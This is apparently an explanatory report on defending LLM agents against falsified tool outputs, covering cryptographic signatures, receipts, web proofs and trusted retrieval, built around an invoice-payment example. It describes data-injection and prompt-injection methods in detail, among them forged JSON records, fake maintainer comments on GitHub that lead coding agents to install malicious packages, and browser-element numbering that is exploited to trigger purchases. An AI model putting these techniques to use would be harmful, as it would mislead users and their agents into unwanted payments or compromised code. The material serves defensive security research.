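# Cryptographic attestation, trusted retrieval and formally checked reasoning as defences for LLM agents: guarantees, costs and remaining attacks

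## What does an agent take on trust when it reads a tool's output?

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model (LLM) and lets the model work through it by calling tools that query databases, search documents, send requests to web services or make payments. The model receives only the tool output from these systems, meaning the rows, documents or messages that come back as text, and uses it to choose its next step. Anyone who can falsify a tool output can therefore steer the agent without giving it an order. Researchers have proposed three families of defence: cryptographic evidence of where a result came from, search systems that control and prove what they retrieve, and formal checks of the reasoning that leads from data to action. Each covers only part of the process from tool call to action.

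### The agent loop and four invoices

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that an agent runs. The agent keeps a running text, called the context, which starts with the developer's rules and a description of the tools, followed by the user's request. The agent sends the whole context to the model, which replies with either a tool call or a final answer. After a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the output to the context and sends everything to the model again, until the model gives a final answer. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) writes such a run as a sequence (u, c₁, o₁, …, c_T, o_T, a_T), where u is the request, each c is a tool call, each o is its output, and a_T is the closing answer or action. Every step after o₁ depends on outputs that the model did not produce and cannot inspect at their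 source.

Suppose a company asks its agent to pay a supplier's invoices between $300 and $600, provided that their total is within the contract limit. The company's database holds four invoices from this supplier, for $120, $340, $560 and $950. A separate document collection holds the current contract, with a limit of $800, and a superseded one, with a limit of $1,000. In an honest run, the agent queries the database (c₁) and gets back $340 and $560 (o₁), which the model adds up to $900. The agent then searches for the contract (c₂) and gets back the current one (o₂). Since $900 exceeds the $800 limit, the agent should refuse to pay.

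Every figure in that run was right, but the model could not verify this. It received two rows without the table they came from, and one contract with no way to check whether a later one existed. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that an agent trusts the tools it invokes and that hardly anyone verifies that trust.

### Where someone can falsify the output

An attacker who wants this payment to go through has five places to work on.

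The most direct attack changes the original record. Someone with write access to the database changes the $560 invoice to $440. The query runs properly, the rows arrive intact, and the model correctly adds $340 and $440, gets $780, and pays. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) carried out such attacks on a production database whose 42 million entries describe a company's software, including which functions call which. In one case they added three made-up functions, among them a safety check that exists nowhere in the code. Before the change, the agent reported that it could not confirm any such check. Afterwards it reasoned soundly from the false entries, tracing the invented chain of calls and concluding that the risk of a well-known database attack appeared to be mitigated. The paper points out that agent tools commonly reach the database through one shared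 login that does not separate readers from writers, so write access is less rare than it sounds.

A false record can arise without an attacker. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes an agent that guesses a customer's subscription plan and saves the guess to its memory store. Four days later, the agent gets the guess back with a record number and a timestamp, looking just like a database lookup. In Bronder's experiments, which used a small artificial task rather than a real memory system, Claude Opus 5 adopted false records from tool results in some trials, but in none of the trials in a separate run where it could consult a reliable checking tool.

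The service can also return a wrong answer from a correct record. If it returns only the $560 invoice, the total falls within the limit and the agent pays. This problem predates agents. *Integrity Authentication for SQL Query Evaluation on Outsourced Databases* (Zhang, Dong and Wang, 2018) surveys two decades of work on companies that store their data with a cloud provider and then have to trust its answers. The provider may cut corners to save computing time it still bills for, malware may corrupt the computation, or a disgruntled employee may alter the results. With agents, the tool itself may also be hostile. *MalTool* (2026) describes tools that plant crafted records in an agent's memory or knowledge base, or delete records the agent depends on.

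An attacker who controls part of the network between the service and the agent, or who has redirected the service's address to another machine, can change $560 to $440 in transit. Ordinary encrypted web connections stop most of these attacks if the agent's software checks the server's certificate. Designers of agent defences tend to rely on this protection. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), for instance, assumes that all retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering and puts network attacks out of scope.

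The agent gets the invoices from a database query, which has an exact condition and therefore one right answer. It gets the contract from a document search, which ranks texts by how closely they resemble the question, and it reads the top results. Answering with the help of documents fetched at the time of the question is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the search returns the superseded contract, the agent compares $900 with $1,000 and pays, even though both contracts are genuine. An outsider can get the same effect by adding a forged contract to the collection, an attack known as corpus poisoning. *V3DB* (2026), a design for searches that come with a proof, lists what a dishonest search operator can do while still returning well-formed results: skip steps, cherry-pick candidates, bias the ranking, or answer from an old copy of the collection while claiming to use a particular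 published version.

### How the model can misread a correct output

Even when data arrives correctly, the model has to interpret it, and text written by the supplier can do damage at this stage. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which the model obeys text planted in the data as an instruction. For example, the memo line of an invoice might tell the agent to ignore the contract limit. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the weakness comes from the design of current models, which enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

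In data injection, by contrast, the agent keeps to its task but acts on planted false facts. The altered database row was one example, and Choi and colleagues found a version that needs no access to the database. A tool's output usually mixes fields that the service fills in with fields that anyone can write. In an email, the mail service generates the message number and the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and body. In the body, an attacker can include the brackets and quotation marks that normally separate messages, followed by a fake message from someone the user trusts. Ordinary software treats all of this as body text. The model interprets punctuation by likelihood rather than by strict rules, so it may process the text as two messages, even when the mail tool has marked the quotation marks as plain characters. In the invoice task, the supplier could use the memo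 line to fake an extra record from the finance department that raises the limit to $1,000.

Choi and colleagues express the difference between the two attacks in a pair of approximations. Let I stand for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the attacker's text, which always sits inside U. Instruction injection succeeds when the model responds much as if A belonged to the instructions:

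LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

Their data injection succeeds when the model responds much as if A belonged to the trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

They count both as indirect prompt injection, but the practical difference is large because a defence that scans for injected commands will find none in the second case.

An attacker can mislead an agent with false data alone, without fake punctuation. In an example from Kariyappa and colleagues, a user wants rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform rates one restaurant 4.5 and the attacker's 3.9, but the attacker controls the descriptive tags on its own listing and uses them to claim a platform rating of 4.9. The agent orders from the attacker. A guardrail that checks whether the order fits the user's request approves it, because the attacker's claimed rating is the highest. *Securing LLM Agents Need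 Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation and says it is hard to remove because an agent must read data to decide anything, so data can sway the decision even when the model doesn't mistake it for a command.

### Five properties of a tool output

People often call data "verified" without distinguishing several properties that can fail separately. Zhang and colleagues define the result R of a query Q on a dataset D as correct if R = Q(D), meaning it equals what the client would have got by running the query on the data itself. They break correctness down into four goals. Authenticity means that the results come from D and have not been tampered with, soundness means that every returned record satisfies the query, completeness means that no matching record is missing, and freshness means that the query ran on the latest data.

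Soundness is measured by precision, the share of returned records that belong in the answer, and completeness by recall, the share of matching records that the service returned. If two invoices match and the service returns only the one for $560, precision is 1 and recall is ½. An agent can catch unsound results by itself, such as a $120 invoice that falls outside the requested range, but it cannot catch incomplete ones because nothing in the output shows that a record is missing.

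For an agent, it helps to split what the survey calls authenticity into origin and integrity, and to add truth, which the definition R = Q(D) does not cover.

| Property | Question | A failure in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Who sent this? | An impostor's server answers in place of the company's database |
| Integrity | Is it unchanged? | The database sends $560 and the agent receives $440 |
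| Completeness | Is anything missing? | The $340 invoice never appears, and the total looks like $560 |
| Freshness | Is it current? | The search returns the genuine contract with the old $1,000 limit |
| Truth | Does it match the world? | A clerk typed $440 for a $560 invoice, and the database reports $440 faithfully |

The most common mistake is to confuse authenticity with truth. The *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for digitally signed certificates, states that the verifiability of a credential does not imply that its claims are true. Models make the same mistake. In *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), an agent chose between two software packages, one of which had a description containing a false statement about the other, for example that its developers had frozen it. The agent chose the package with the false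 description in all 72 test cases without a signature and in 69 of 72 with a valid one, and in half the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Other models resisted, some of them completely. The signature showed who had published the package but had no bearing on whether the publisher's claim about the rival package was true.

### The cryptographic tools

Five building blocks recur in the defences, and each covers a different part of the table.

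A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string that serves as its fingerprint. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. An agent that already holds the right hash of the contract will notice if even one digit has been altered. But if the hash arrives with the file, an attacker who replaces one can replace both.

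A digital signature closes that gap. The sender signs the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, this provides evidence of origin, evidence that the data is unchanged, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot later deny having signed. A signature does not keep the data secret. It also remains valid when the facts change, so the signature on the superseded contract still passes the check.

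HMAC, the keyed-hash message authentication code, does a similar job with one secret key that sender and receiver share. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, give the formula, which in simplified form is

tag = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ M))

where M is the message, H a hash function, K₁ and K₂ two fixed variations on the shared key, and ‖ joins two strings together. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares tags. Unlike a signature, the tag convinces only the two parties. Either of them could have made it, so an auditor who later looks into the payment cannot tell whether the database or the agent's own software produced it.

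A commitment fixes a value so that its owner can reveal it later but cannot change it in the meantime. According to the Weizmann Institute's description, a commitment both hides the value and binds the sender to it, but these requirements conflict, so at least one must rely on a computation being too hard rather than impossible. For tool outputs, binding matters more. The company could publish a short commitment to its whole invoice table every night, and if someone rewrote a row the next morning, the table would no longer match. Merkle trees, which are trees of hashes, let a reader check one row against such a commitment without downloading the table.

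A zero-knowledge proof lets one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. ZKProof (2022), a reference work by researchers and companies in the field, gives the example of someone who holds a signed birth certificate and proves they are at least 18 without disclosing their date of birth. The proof system must also be complete, so that honest proofs of true statements are accepted, and sound, so that a cheating prover cannot get a false statement accepted. The database operator could prove that the invoices between $300 and $600 in the committed table add up to $900, and keep the $120 and $950 invoices private. The agent would then know that no invoice in that range had been left out of the total, but not whether the table was last month's or whether the clerk had typed the amounts correctly.

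### What the three families of defence try to establish

Cryptographic attestation, meaning signed or otherwise checkable evidence about a result, aims to show that the figures came from the company's database, or from a stated computation on it, and that nobody altered them afterwards. Some schemes rely on secure hardware that signs a statement of which program it loaded. Trusted retrieval aims to keep forged contracts out of the collection, to record each document's provenance (where it came from and who has handled it), and, in designs such as V3DB, to prove that the search followed its published method on a fixed copy of the collection. Formal checking begins once the data has arrived. A solver or theorem prover, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, tests whether the agent's conclusion follows from its premises. It cannot do this on free-running text, so *Proof-Carrying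 Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) verifies structured objects derived from the model's output, such as reasoning steps with explicit premises or proposed actions with their preconditions. In the invoice task, such a checker can confirm that $340 and $560 make $900 and that $900 exceeds $800. Given the superseded contract, it would also confirm that $900 is within $1,000, because it doesn't check whether the contract is current.

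## How often do agents act on false tool outputs?

Agents often act on false tool outputs if the outputs are plausible. In experiments from 2026, they did so in anywhere from under a tenth of runs to nearly all, depending on the tool and the model. The experimenters planted the false data, so these figures measure how often agents act on a false output they have received, not how often tools return false outputs in ordinary use.

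### Progress against planted instructions

Developers have put most of their effort into defending against instructions hidden in data, and the newest models have become hard to fool that way. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed commands in tool responses that were meant to replace the agent's task, and 26% of them succeeded against GPT-4o. Anthropic later published results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). When Opus 5 controlled a web browser, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Anthropic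 says Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

An agent that resists planted instructions can still be misled by planted facts. Choi and colleagues tested both attacks on the same GPT-5.2 agent with no added defence. Instruction injection succeeded 0.2% of the time, and data injection succeeded 49.1% of the time.

### How a comment passes for a trusted record

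The data injection attack works because the model reads punctuation loosely, so text inside one field can pass for a separate record. In JSON, a common format for tool outputs, braces enclose a record and quotation marks enclose a field, and the tool puts a backslash before any quotation mark within a field's text. Against GPT-5.2, injections using quotation marks with backslashes succeeded in 41.8% of cases. Injections using dollar signs in place of the quotation marks, which no JSON program would accept, succeeded in 38.8%. The structure of the fake data mattered more than the punctuation. Depending on the model, a complete fake record succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for a few loose fake fields.

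These figures come from simple questions about a single tool output, such as who wrote the first comment. Choi and colleagues asked these questions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They also tested the attack on web pages, which browser agents usually reduce to a numbered list of buttons and text. On web pages, it succeeded in a third of cases against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and in every case against the two GPT models.

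The attack also worked on real products. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser all number the elements of a page in order, so an attacker can predict the numbers. On a test shop, the researchers posted a product review containing a line that looked like the entry for a "Read More" button but carried the number of the shop's "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to open the rest of the text and bought the product instead. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking, but its message named the website and not the button. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas because that browser gives page elements random identifiers.

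Three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI, treated forged content on GitHub as genuine. In one attack, the user asked the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended. An outsider had posted a comment containing a fake second comment, apparently by the maintainer, that recommended a malicious package. The agent asked for permission to install the package, describing it as the maintainer's suggestion.

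Another attack forged the agent's own history. The outsider proposed a malicious code change whose description contained a fake tool call and a fake result showing harmless code. The agent concluded that it had already fetched and reviewed the change, and merged it without reading the actual code. Here too the agents asked for approval first, but a person who sees only the agent's account is unlikely to notice that it rests on forged facts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

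### Which defences stopped data injection

Choi and colleagues compared defences in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated office, chat, banking and travel tools. They ran GPT-5.2 on 96 ordinary tasks and attacked it with 935 existing instruction injections and 108 new data injections. Instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under every defence, but data injections succeeded far more often under at least some of them.

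| Defence | How it works | Successful data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected commands | 50.0% |
| LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans its steps before it reads any data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Each field name gets an unpredictable suffix | 28.7% |
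| CaMeL without policies | A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Rules also limit what the agent may do with untrusted values | 23.1% |
| Progent | Policies restrict which tool calls the agent may make | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | The rules also cover indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard and AlignmentCheck failed against data injections because neither checks whether the data is true. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 through because the agent was still doing what the user wanted. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the injected data as the reason in only one case.

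CaMeL records where each value came from and blocks actions that depend on untrusted values. Its strict form stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. The normal form stopped fewer attacks, partly because a bug removed the "untrusted" label from values when the second model extracted them from a tool output. Agents using Progent or random field names completed 81.4% and 83.3% of ordinary tasks, respectively, but these defences still let through more than a fifth of the attacks.

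With random field names, a forged field without the right suffix rarely fooled the model when it was looking for one particular field. But when the model had to add up a whole list, it often counted the forged entry along with the real ones. A supplier could exploit this against the invoice agent by writing a fake $120 credit note into an invoice's memo line, which would lower the total from $900 to $780 and bring it under the contract limit.

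The standard remedy in ordinary software is sanitisation, which strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from any field outsiders can write to. The researchers tested it only on single questions, outside AgentDojo. It cut the attack success rate to 0–3.0% on JSON and 0–26.7% on web pages. It also damaged legitimate text such as web addresses and file paths, so accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72% on JSON and from 98–100% to 67–81% on web pages.

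All of these defences assume that the service is honest and fills in its own fields correctly. *SPILLWAY*, a defence published in November 2026, explicitly excludes from its threat model a tool provider that itself writes an attacker's values into identity fields, which an agent uses to tell one recipient or account from another. If the company's database returns the wrong bank account for a supplier, separating trusted from untrusted fields will not help.

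### When the tool itself is wrong

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, dropped the assumption of an honest service and falsified the tools' answers directly. They tested 14 models: four versions of Qwen3, two each of Gemini (3.7 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite), Gemma 4, GPT-5.4 (mini and nano) and GPT-OSS, plus DeepSeek V4 Flash and Muse Glimmer 30B. The agents worked with three tools:

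- a web search, for 418 factual questions, with results rewritten to support a wrong answer;
- a sub-agent, meaning a second model that does part of the work, which summarised papers and novels and got one main claim wrong;
- a code executor, for 300 arithmetic problems, which returned numbers up to twice too large or too small, half of them with the sign reversed.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content ended up in the agent's final answer. Averaged over the models, it was 68.0% for search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for the code executor. Adopting a false output can be reasonable, because people give agents tools to supply what the model doesn't know. The override rate therefore measures adoption only on items that the model answered correctly without the tool. It was 56.4% for search, 26.8% for the sub-agent and 33.5% for the code executor. GPT-5.4 mini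 solved 93.1% of the arithmetic problems by itself, but when the executor returned a wrong number, it gave up its correct answer about half the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 7.1% of cases and Muse Glimmer in 4.7%, though Muse Glimmer still adopted 67.7% of the false search results.

Agents adopted less plausible falsehoods less often, but still adopted some. Asked for the German chancellor, an agent might get search results naming Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, or results giving an unrelated answer, such as the number 11. Agents adopted unrelated answers in 12.6% of cases. When the code executor returned numbers that were off by a factor of between 2 and about 100, agents adopted 24.5% of them.

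The invoice agent is in a worse position than most of these test agents, because no model knows from its training what a supplier has billed. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that models accepted false results more often for facts that change quickly and for papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. Errors also compound. When six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, their accuracy on 54 problems fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% if both tools returned false results.

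Larger models generally did somewhat better, but the problem remained. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the search questions. These models adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the plausible falsehoods, but the sample is too small to rank them.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the invoice task. Agents answered questions about small tables of sales, stock and similar data. A program between the tool and the agent altered query results but left the tables correct. In one case the agent received the right top revenue, $450,000, next to the name of the wrong shop. On 34 numerical tasks in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, the success rate fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini, 38% for Qwen3.6-35B and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the false result without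 checking it in 79% of the runs in which it received one, although it could have read the correct table. The same model succeeded on 53% and 62% of the tasks in two other frameworks, so the choice of framework also affects the success rate.

These experiments all used models released before autumn 2026. Newer models may resist false tool outputs better, as they have with planted instructions, but the GPT-5.2 results showed that a model's score on planted instructions does not predict how well it resists false outputs.

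### Whether agents notice

Agents often noticed that something was wrong but passed on the false answer anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote before answering. In the arithmetic runs where the thinking version of Qwen3-235B adopted a false number, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and stated the correct value 64.2% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning mentioned a conflict only 4.1% of the time, but OpenAI releases summaries of the reasoning rather than the full text, so the two models are hard to compare. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content came with a warning, or 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, which warned far more often than the other models.

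In a subset of six models, telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls helped a little, lowering average adoption of false outputs from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for arithmetic. Labelling search results as low-reliability lowered adoption to 70.3%. Retraining three open models on examples of resistance did no better; the largest gain was 4.7 percentage points.

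A warning label can also make an agent discard good data. In Bronder's test, Claude Opus 5 had to report the code assigned to an item, or abstain. When the tool record was correct, the model used its code in 11 of 12 trials with a plain record, but in only 3 of 12 when extra fields marked the record as unchecked. When the record was false, the model adopted its code in 14 of 24 trials without those fields and 15 of 24 with them. The sample is small, and the rate for the plain false record fell to 7 of 24 in a repeat four days later, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, the test showed no sign that the label helped the model tell true records from false ones.

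Findings differ on whether models accept a false claim more readily when it comes from a tool. Bronder found that when the user's message had announced both records in advance, false text in that message worked at least as well as a false tool result, succeeding in 60 of 60 trials against 57 of 60. Yang and colleagues found little difference for search results. With arithmetic, however, models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers from the code executor and 1.8% of the same numbers when the user supplied them.

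### Rejecting the output or checking it again

An agent might do better with no tool than with an unreliable one. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the agent's prompt, tools and step limit fixed and varying only whether each call returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or none. One of their tests was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They scored the answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100.

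| Model and task | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator (accuracy) | 83% | 52% | 14% |

In every case, agents did worse with the misleading tool than with no tool. The models are old, and the misleading evidence in the HotpotQA rows was crude, consisting of paragraphs from the wrong pages. GPT-4o runs on this evidence averaged 7.81 of the 8 permitted steps, so part of the sharp drop in scores probably comes from agents running out of steps before they could answer. For a payment agent, running out of steps would be much safer than making a wrong payment. But Qwen2.5-7B also did badly, with an F1 of 9.5, when the wrong pages were on related topics.

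The study also tested a filter that repeated each query and rejected answers that didn't agree. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected nearly all the false results when most results were false, but the final answers improved only modestly because the model then had to rely on its own knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filter made things worse. An invoice agent has no such knowledge to use, so if it rejects the database's answer, it can only stop and ask.

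Repeating a task helps if the agent receives correct data the second time. Tao and Yin had Claude Haiku 4.5 do each of 118 tasks twice and keep the second answer. When only the first result was false, success rose from 89% to 100%, and the average time rose from 17 to 36 seconds. Explicitly telling the model to verify the first answer was not clearly better than repeating the task. In a separate test on public tables, the second attempt was right all 48 times when it received correct data and none of the 48 times when the data was false again.

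### Ordinary errors and deliberate falsification

That last result reflects the main practical difference between a mistake and an attack. A timeout, a unit error or a mislabelled row may well disappear on the next query. Someone who controls the tool or the database can return the same false answer every time, and can choose one that looks normal and leads to the action they want. For example, an invoice for $440 is no more suspicious than one for $560. Ordinary faults, such as outdated records, can also persist, but nobody chose their values to get a payment approved.

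Choi and colleagues' forgeries are always deliberate, such as an invoice memo written to imitate a database record. The false outputs in the other experiments could be accidental or deliberate, since they could come from a faulty program, a hostile tool or a false document planted in a searched collection. Agents can also report results that no tool returned, which is a model error rather than a data error. Yang and colleagues fixed their false values in advance and did not adapt them to each model, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than their averages suggest.

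Tao and Yin tested conditions closer to an attack by falsifying results repeatedly, with a probability between 25% and 100% for each eligible tool output. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent received false data, made a fresh check and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check also returned false data.

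## What does a signature on a tool call or result prove?

A valid signature on a tool's result proves that someone with the signing key signed exactly those bytes. If the signed message also identifies the request, the session and the time, the agent can tell that the result answers its own request and isn't a replay of an earlier one. The signature does not prove that the result is true or complete, and how far the agent can rely on it depends on who signed it. Signing and checking take from under 0.1 to about 8 milliseconds per message in published designs. Producing evidence of a reply from a server that signs nothing takes longer, adding at least half a second per call in one set of tests.

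### A signed exchange, step by step

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) found that MCP version 1.0 does not sign messages or protect against repeated ones, and relies on the encrypted connection instead. An encrypted connection protects data only between its two ends. If a gateway sits between the agent and the database, there are two connections, and the gateway can change whatever passes between them. A signature on the message itself stays with the data across both connections. *MCPSecBench* (2025) reports that attackers placed between agent and server succeeded every time on three MCP platforms under controlled conditions.

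Suppose the company's database signs its replies to the invoice agent. Combining features of several designs, the exchange would work like this:

1. **Fix the byte format.** A request for invoices between $300 and $600 can list the minimum or the maximum first. Programs treat the two versions as the same request, but their hashes differ. Both sides therefore convert the data to one canonical form, with a set field order, no optional spaces and one spelling for each number. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, uses a published standard for this, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme.
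2. **Hash the arguments and the result.** The database computes h₁ = H("request" ‖ arguments) and h₂ = H("result" ‖ result), both in canonical form. The labels stop an attacker from passing off the hash of a request as the hash of a result.
3. **Add the context.** The database puts together the message m = (server, session, tool, h₁, h₂, time, nonce), where the nonce is a random number for one-time use. The parts need clear boundaries. Otherwise session 12 with tool 3 would produce the same string as session 1 with tool 23.
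4. **Sign.** The database computes σ = Sign(private key, m) and sends the result, m and σ.
5. **Verify.** The agent's software, not the model, recomputes both hashes from the request it sent and the result it received. It checks σ with the database's public key, compares the other fields with what it expects, and only then passes the rows to the model.

Each field stops a different attack.

| Signed field | What it stops | Example |
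|---|---|---|
| Hash of the result | Alteration | Someone changes $560 to $440 on the way |
| Hash of the arguments | An answer to a different question | The genuine reply for $300 to $500, which contains only the $340 invoice |
| Server and tool | An answer from a different source | A signed reply from the company's test database |
| Session | An answer meant for someone else | The reply to a user who may see only some of the invoices |
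| Time | Replay of an old message | Last week's reply, from before the $560 invoice arrived |
| Nonce | Replay of a recent message | A second copy of a signed payment order, seconds after the first |

The last two fields work only if the receiver keeps track of them. In Maloyan and Namiot's design, the agent's software accepts messages up to 30 seconds old and remembers the last 1,000 nonces from each server. A server that sent more than about 33 messages a second would fill that memory within 30 seconds, and the software would then have to refuse messages or risk accepting a repeat. In Guan's design, the client chooses the nonce and the signer includes it in the signed reply. This gives better protection, because nobody could have signed a reply with that nonce before the client sent it.

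None of these fields would reveal that the database had left out the $340 invoice, which takes a proof of query correctness.

### Signatures by the agent's platform or the tool's server

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Agent Receipts, an open specification in which the platform running the agent signs a record of each action the agent takes. Anyone who edits the record later breaks the signature, but the platform can sign a false record. If the record shows a $440 invoice, the company knows only that the platform claims to have received $440. Pipelock, a security product, moves the signing key to a separate program beside the agent. A hijacked agent can't reach the key there, but the operator still controls it.

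An agent can check the signature from a tool's server before it acts. Signet, an add-on for MCP, lets each server sign its responses with its own key, so neither the platform nor someone on the network can forge them. But the server may only be relaying data from another source. If an outside firm runs an invoice tool that fetches rows from the company's database, the firm's signature proves that the firm sent the rows, but not that they came from the database. The company has to trust fewer parties when the data is signed closer to the original record.

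### Receipts from the service that received the call

In Figuera's own protocol, Sello, the service that receives an agent's request carries it out and then writes a receipt for the agent's owner. The receipt records the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. The owner's encryption key is in the authorisation token that the agent shows the service. The token is signed by its issuer, so a hijacked agent can't swap in another key.

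The agent can't read these receipts, so they can't stop a wrong payment, but they help the owner discover it afterwards. If a gateway changed $560 to $440 on the way to the agent, the agent's own records would show $440, and the hash would not match the one in the database's receipt. On a laptop, creating a receipt took 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Those times exclude communication with a public log, which Figuera did not measure.

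Several attacks remain. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and Figuera reports that no service had adopted Sello by May 2026. A dishonest service can sign a receipt for something that never happened, or issue a new receipt for an old event. The log's operator can also return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten will pass every check. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from different services to catch some false ones. For example, a real payment should leave receipts at both the bank and the database.

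### Signatures by an intermediary

Guan designed AEX for companies that reach language models through gateways and other intermediaries, but the same method would suit any tool that exchanges JSON. Either the provider or a trusted gateway adds a signed object to each response that ties a hash of the request to a hash of the response. The client can bind the whole request or only certain fields. If it binds only certain fields, the hash also records which of them were absent, so an intermediary can't fill one in without detection.

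Intermediaries often have good reasons to change a response, such as removing personal details or merging a reply that arrived in pieces. In AEX, each trusted intermediary signs a receipt linking the hash of what it received to the hash of what it passed on. The client can then follow the chain back to the original output, though it may see only hashes of the earlier versions. Guan acknowledges that a receipt doesn't show that a change was correct or reasonable. If a gateway added up the invoices and returned only the total, its receipt would be just as valid for $780 as for $900. In a simulation on one machine, checking a response took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the number of receipts and whether the response arrived in pieces.

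*TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to let agents use routing services such as OpenRouter and Zapier without having to trust them. These services hold the access keys for many providers and forward agents' requests. The agent and the router act together as a single client, each holding part of the connection's encryption keys. The agent can then check the provider's identity and detect changes to the reply, and the provider doesn't have to modify anything. Assembling each request without revealing the agent's or the router's private data added 0.19 seconds of computing. The basic design assumes that the provider is honest and that the router follows the protocol, even if its operator is greedy or curious. A router under an attacker's control might not follow it.

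### Web proofs for servers that sign nothing

Most web services don't sign their replies, and an encrypted web connection doesn't let the client prove to others what the server sent. The client and server share the keys that protect the data, so the client could forge a conversation afterwards, just as either party can produce an HMAC tag. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with web proofs produced using a tool called TLSNotary.

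The host, the machine that runs the agent, connects to the server jointly with a second party, the notary. Neither can complete the connection alone, but only the host can read the data. The connection looks ordinary to the server. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the whole conversation without having seen its contents. The host can then show a verifier the invoice rows without revealing its password. The verifier checks the rows against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

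Web proofs guard against a dishonest host. If the company rents its agent from an outside firm, that firm could change $560 to $440 before the model reads it. With web proofs, the company's payment system could refuse to pay until it had evidence of what the database sent.

The verifier has to trust both the server and the notary. A notary that colludes with the host, or anyone who steals the notary's key, could certify a conversation that never took place, so the company shouldn't accept a notary run by the firm that hosts the agent. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the role among several organisations or running the notary in secure hardware, which added about 12% to the total time of a 32-message session. They acknowledge that their scheme does not guarantee freshness, so a host could present Monday's genuine proof on Tuesday to hide an invoice that arrived in between.

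The researchers measured the delay on calls to language models, with requests of 500 bytes and replies of 1 kilobyte.

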